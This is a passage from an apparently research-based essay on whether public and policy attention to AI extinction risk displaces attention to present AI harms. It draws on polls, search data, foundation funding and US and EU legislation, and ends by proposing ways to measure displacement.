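The headlines made people take extinction more seriously. Six of the seven changes for immediate risks were also positive, whereas they should have been negative if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. The exception is a drop in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed significance at the 5% level and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that question, so a fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

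These are good experiments on a narrow question. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they saw five headlines once. Months of coverage might affect people differently. Comparing them with a control group that read nothing also doesn't test much of what critics fear, that stories about extinction will replace stories about wrongful arrests. If an editor drops a story about arrests, readers won't learn about them, even if they say they are concerned about bias in general.

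In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The experiments did not test how newsrooms, foundations or parliaments divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of view. This could happen even if public opinion did not change.

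### What worries people and what moves them

Recent polls show that many Americans worry about both present and future AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The second figure was 55% in March, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same year.

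Despite three years of warnings about machines escaping control, most people in a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%).

The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Most people first heard of ChatGPT and of the extinction warnings within a few months of each other, so either could have caused the rise.

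YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction makes people worry less about other problems, liberals' concern about jobs and bias should have fallen relative to conservatives' over those years. Pollsters who asked both groups about these present harms could check whether it did.

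All these polls let people worry about as many things as they like, but voters and politicians have to set priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. So extinction and present harms may both be losing attention to issues such as the cost of living.

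Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which worries make people want to act. They want the public to demand rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe, and were looking for messages that would persuade people to do so. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. They had to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them call everything important.

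Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, those about inequality and mental health near the bottom, and those about existential risk lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can greatly lower its score. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Respondents were also saying what would move them, which often differs from what people do. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, since many thought it was up to them to retrain.

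Still, a theme this unpopular is unlikely to draw much public attention away from other problems. The low score for inequality should also worry critics of AGI talk, because many of them campaign on closely related issues. "Present harms" covers both a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot, which many parents can imagine happening to their own child, and a biased hospital program, which most patients will never hear of. Public attention may be shifting away from problems like the hospital program more because of chatbot cases than because of warnings about extinction.

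### Searches, followers and the environmental precedent

Fears of extinction from AI became major news between 22 March and 30 May 2023, with the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction risk. If attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, present harms should have received less attention soon afterwards. The evidence from that year consists of new policies, Google searches, social media followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism, and each kind is weak by itself.

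Google searches for most of the best-known critics and their organisations stayed about as common or became more common during and after that spring. After allowing for general interest in AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches about existential risk went with an increase of about 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, which fits the distraction argument, but copyright covers far more than AI. There was no clear effect for most of the other topics.

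These are correlations, and a single news story quoting both Hinton and Bender would lead people to look up both. Still, they suggest that the two sides often gain attention from the same events.

Trippenbach and colleagues extended the search record to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023 and stayed very low otherwise. Even the Bletchley Park summit had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, rose at the same time. So a present harm, rather than a warning about superintelligence, led people to look for information about rules. Searches are a volatile measure, though, and people who already know about a danger don't need to look it up.

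The same critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast in spring 2023 as before, and Bender and Meredith Whittaker saw sudden jumps. Later counts would mean little because many academics have left the site.

The environmental comparison is about whether attention to a large future danger has crowded out a present one. Climate change gets far more international attention than air pollution, which contributes to roughly a tenth of deaths worldwide. But rich countries had mostly brought their air pollution under control before they began to worry about the climate, and their exposure to dirty outdoor air kept falling over the past decade. This counts against the view, held by some people, that climate change has been a distraction. In poorer countries, air pollution stayed terrible. Trippenbach and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson, that separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and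 energy eventually combined into a lasting political programme. They offer this as a guide to what is possible, not a prediction.

The climate precedent fits AI poorly in one respect. Burning less coal reduces both air pollution and climate change, so campaigners on either problem can support the same policy, whereas removing bias from hospital software does little to keep a superintelligence under control.

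### Where the money goes

The critics' organisations raised more money after the 2023 warnings than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's research institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects.

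In 2025 ten foundations pledged a larger sum, $500 million over five years, for work on democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. In 2026 a pooled fund gave $500,000 each to nine organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026).

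Money for AI safety has grown faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders, whose funding adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total.

| Purpose | Rough amount | What it counts | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI | $650 billion in 2026 | Planned spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out other companies |
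| AI safety | $1.85 billion in 2026 | Expected giving by 13 funders | Counts some grants twice and leaves out companies' own research |
| Present harms | $100 million a year | Average for Humanity AI | Leaves out other donors, regulators and civil rights lawyers |

By these figures, AI safety gets 18 times as much money as present harms, but the comparison is unfair. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is Manifund's guess, and part of it is for AI's effects on young people, which is a present harm. The figure for present harms covers just one group of foundations, and it leaves out spending that would not appear in any list of AI grants, such as the cost of suing a police force over a wrongful arrest.

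The gap between spending on building AI and spending on everything else is too large for such errors to matter. The four companies plan to spend about $350 for every dollar that the listed funders expect to give to AI safety, and Fitzgerald's higher estimate of the companies' spending would raise that to nearly $400. If every safety donor switched to present harms, the companies would still outspend them by hundreds to one.

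None of these records shows a funder moving money between present harms and future risk. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the big safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that public attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Later figures fit this, with about $800 million of the expected increase between 2025 and 2026 coming from three established funders, Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic.

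The clearest transfer to another cause is to malaria prevention. Coefficient and its main donors invest in some AI and biosecurity companies. In October they said that by default they would give their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they would have no financial interest in the AI policies they support. According to Manifund, the charity's website reports that Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments by the end of 2027.

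Lists of grants leave out those a foundation considered but never made, which limits their value as evidence. If a donor who became rich from AI in 2026 chose to fund safety instead of civil rights, the lists would not show any money moving from one to the other. The OpenAI Foundation is the most important case to watch because it is new, large and still deciding what to fund.

Crowding out may be easier to find among workers than among donors. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who leave other careers for AI safety or biosecurity. Some of them must have left useful work. If many of them were auditing algorithms for bias, work on present harms lost skilled people even though no foundation cut a grant.

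### Two kinds of law

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026), journalist Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the tobacco executives who met in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. In his view, AI companies protect themselves from regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. If this strategy works, we should see laws on present harms stall while politicians discuss superintelligence.

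That did not happen in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered dangerous future models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and other current problems. The Bletchley summit fits Kayser-Bril's theory better, since three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers. The British organisers said they chose this focus because other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms.

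State legislatures have done most American lawmaking on AI since then. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Only two major laws from that year were mainly about the most advanced models: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Counting measures gives a study committee the same weight as a ban, so it helps to compare the main laws of Congress and of the places that have regulated frontier models.

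| Place | Laws on present harms | Laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safeguards for companion chatbots (October 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
| New York | Safeguards for companion chatbots (May 2025) | RAISE Act (December 2025) |
| Illinois | Discrimination by AI in hiring (August 2024), AI therapy (August 2025) | SB 315 (July 2026) |
| European Union | AI Act's bans and rules for high-risk uses (2024) | AI Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models (2024) |
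| US Congress | Intimate deepfakes (May 2025) | None |

The frontier laws are fairly modest. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

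All three states also passed laws on present harms within about a year of their frontier laws, so complete displacement is very unlikely. This does not rule out partial displacement, because large states with busy legislatures pass more laws of every kind. Without SB 53, California might have passed four laws on present harms instead of three.

Failed and delayed laws are therefore more informative. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to limit how employers use software to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that it was too broad and would burden businesses using harmless tools. He may also have felt that SB 53 was enough AI regulation for one year, but none of his stated reasons concerned extinction.

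In 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious American law against algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025, after businesses complained about the cost, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Colorado had no law on frontier AI that could have interfered with this one.

The European Union comes closest to the pattern that critics describe. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include the most powerful ones, began to apply in August 2025. Three months later the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. People refused a job because of a faulty program would therefore wait longer for protection. But the Commission's reasons were that technical standards were late and that European companies needed relief from regulation. The high-risk rules were also the original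 core of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, without removing the others.

In Washington, President Trump has opposed both rules on AI's present harms and rules on powerful models. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended its protections against bias and its requirements for powerful models. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in it he criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name. There is more evidence that business lobbying and hostility to regulation have held back American law on present harms than that fear of superintelligence has.

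The public would support much more of both. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

### A study that could settle it

Most of the evidence so far has the same gap. Concern about jobs, grants to critics and laws on present harms have all grown since 2023, but they might have grown faster without AGI in the news. A study would have to estimate how much faster. Let Δ*A* be the extra effort that goes to AGI, and Δ*P* the change in effort on present harms compared with what would otherwise have happened. The rate of displacement is then

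*D* = −Δ*P* / Δ*A*.

If *D* is 1, each extra hour spent on AGI means one less hour spent on present harms. If *D* is 0, the time spent on present harms doesn't change, and if *D* is negative, that time increases.

Suppose one group of newspapers reports heavily on an extinction warning and publishes 40 more stories about AGI than usual over the next year. Its stories about present harms rise from 100 to 110, while those at similar newspapers that ignored the warning rise from 100 to 118. The first group therefore published eight fewer stories about present harms than we would expect, even though its total rose, and *D* is 8/40, or 0.2.

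Similar newspapers are hard to find, since editors who care about AGI probably differ in other ways. Chance events can help. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg showed in 2007 that American officials were less likely to send relief after disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, when the news was full of sport. Some warnings about AGI have come out on quiet days and others on the day of an election or an earthquake. Researchers could compare what newspapers and legislators did about present harms in the months after each kind of warning. They would need many warnings, and would have to ignore the first few days, when an earthquake keeps every AI story off the front page.

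For skilled people, a better method is to follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant to change careers. Comparing the two groups over a few years would show what the successful applicants would probably have done without the grant, and how many of them would have worked on present harms. BlueDot had made more than 1,200 grants of various kinds by November 2026, so the numbers might be large enough if it kept good records and was willing to share them. Foundations could do something similar by publishing the proposals they nearly funded.

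Law will be the hardest to study this way, because three states with major frontier laws are too few for statistics and each passed its law for its own reasons. The best evidence would come from committee calendars, drafts and interviews with the staff who decided which bills got a hearing. If SB 53 or the RAISE Act pushed aside a bill on present harms, someone in the California or New York state government probably remembers which bill it was.
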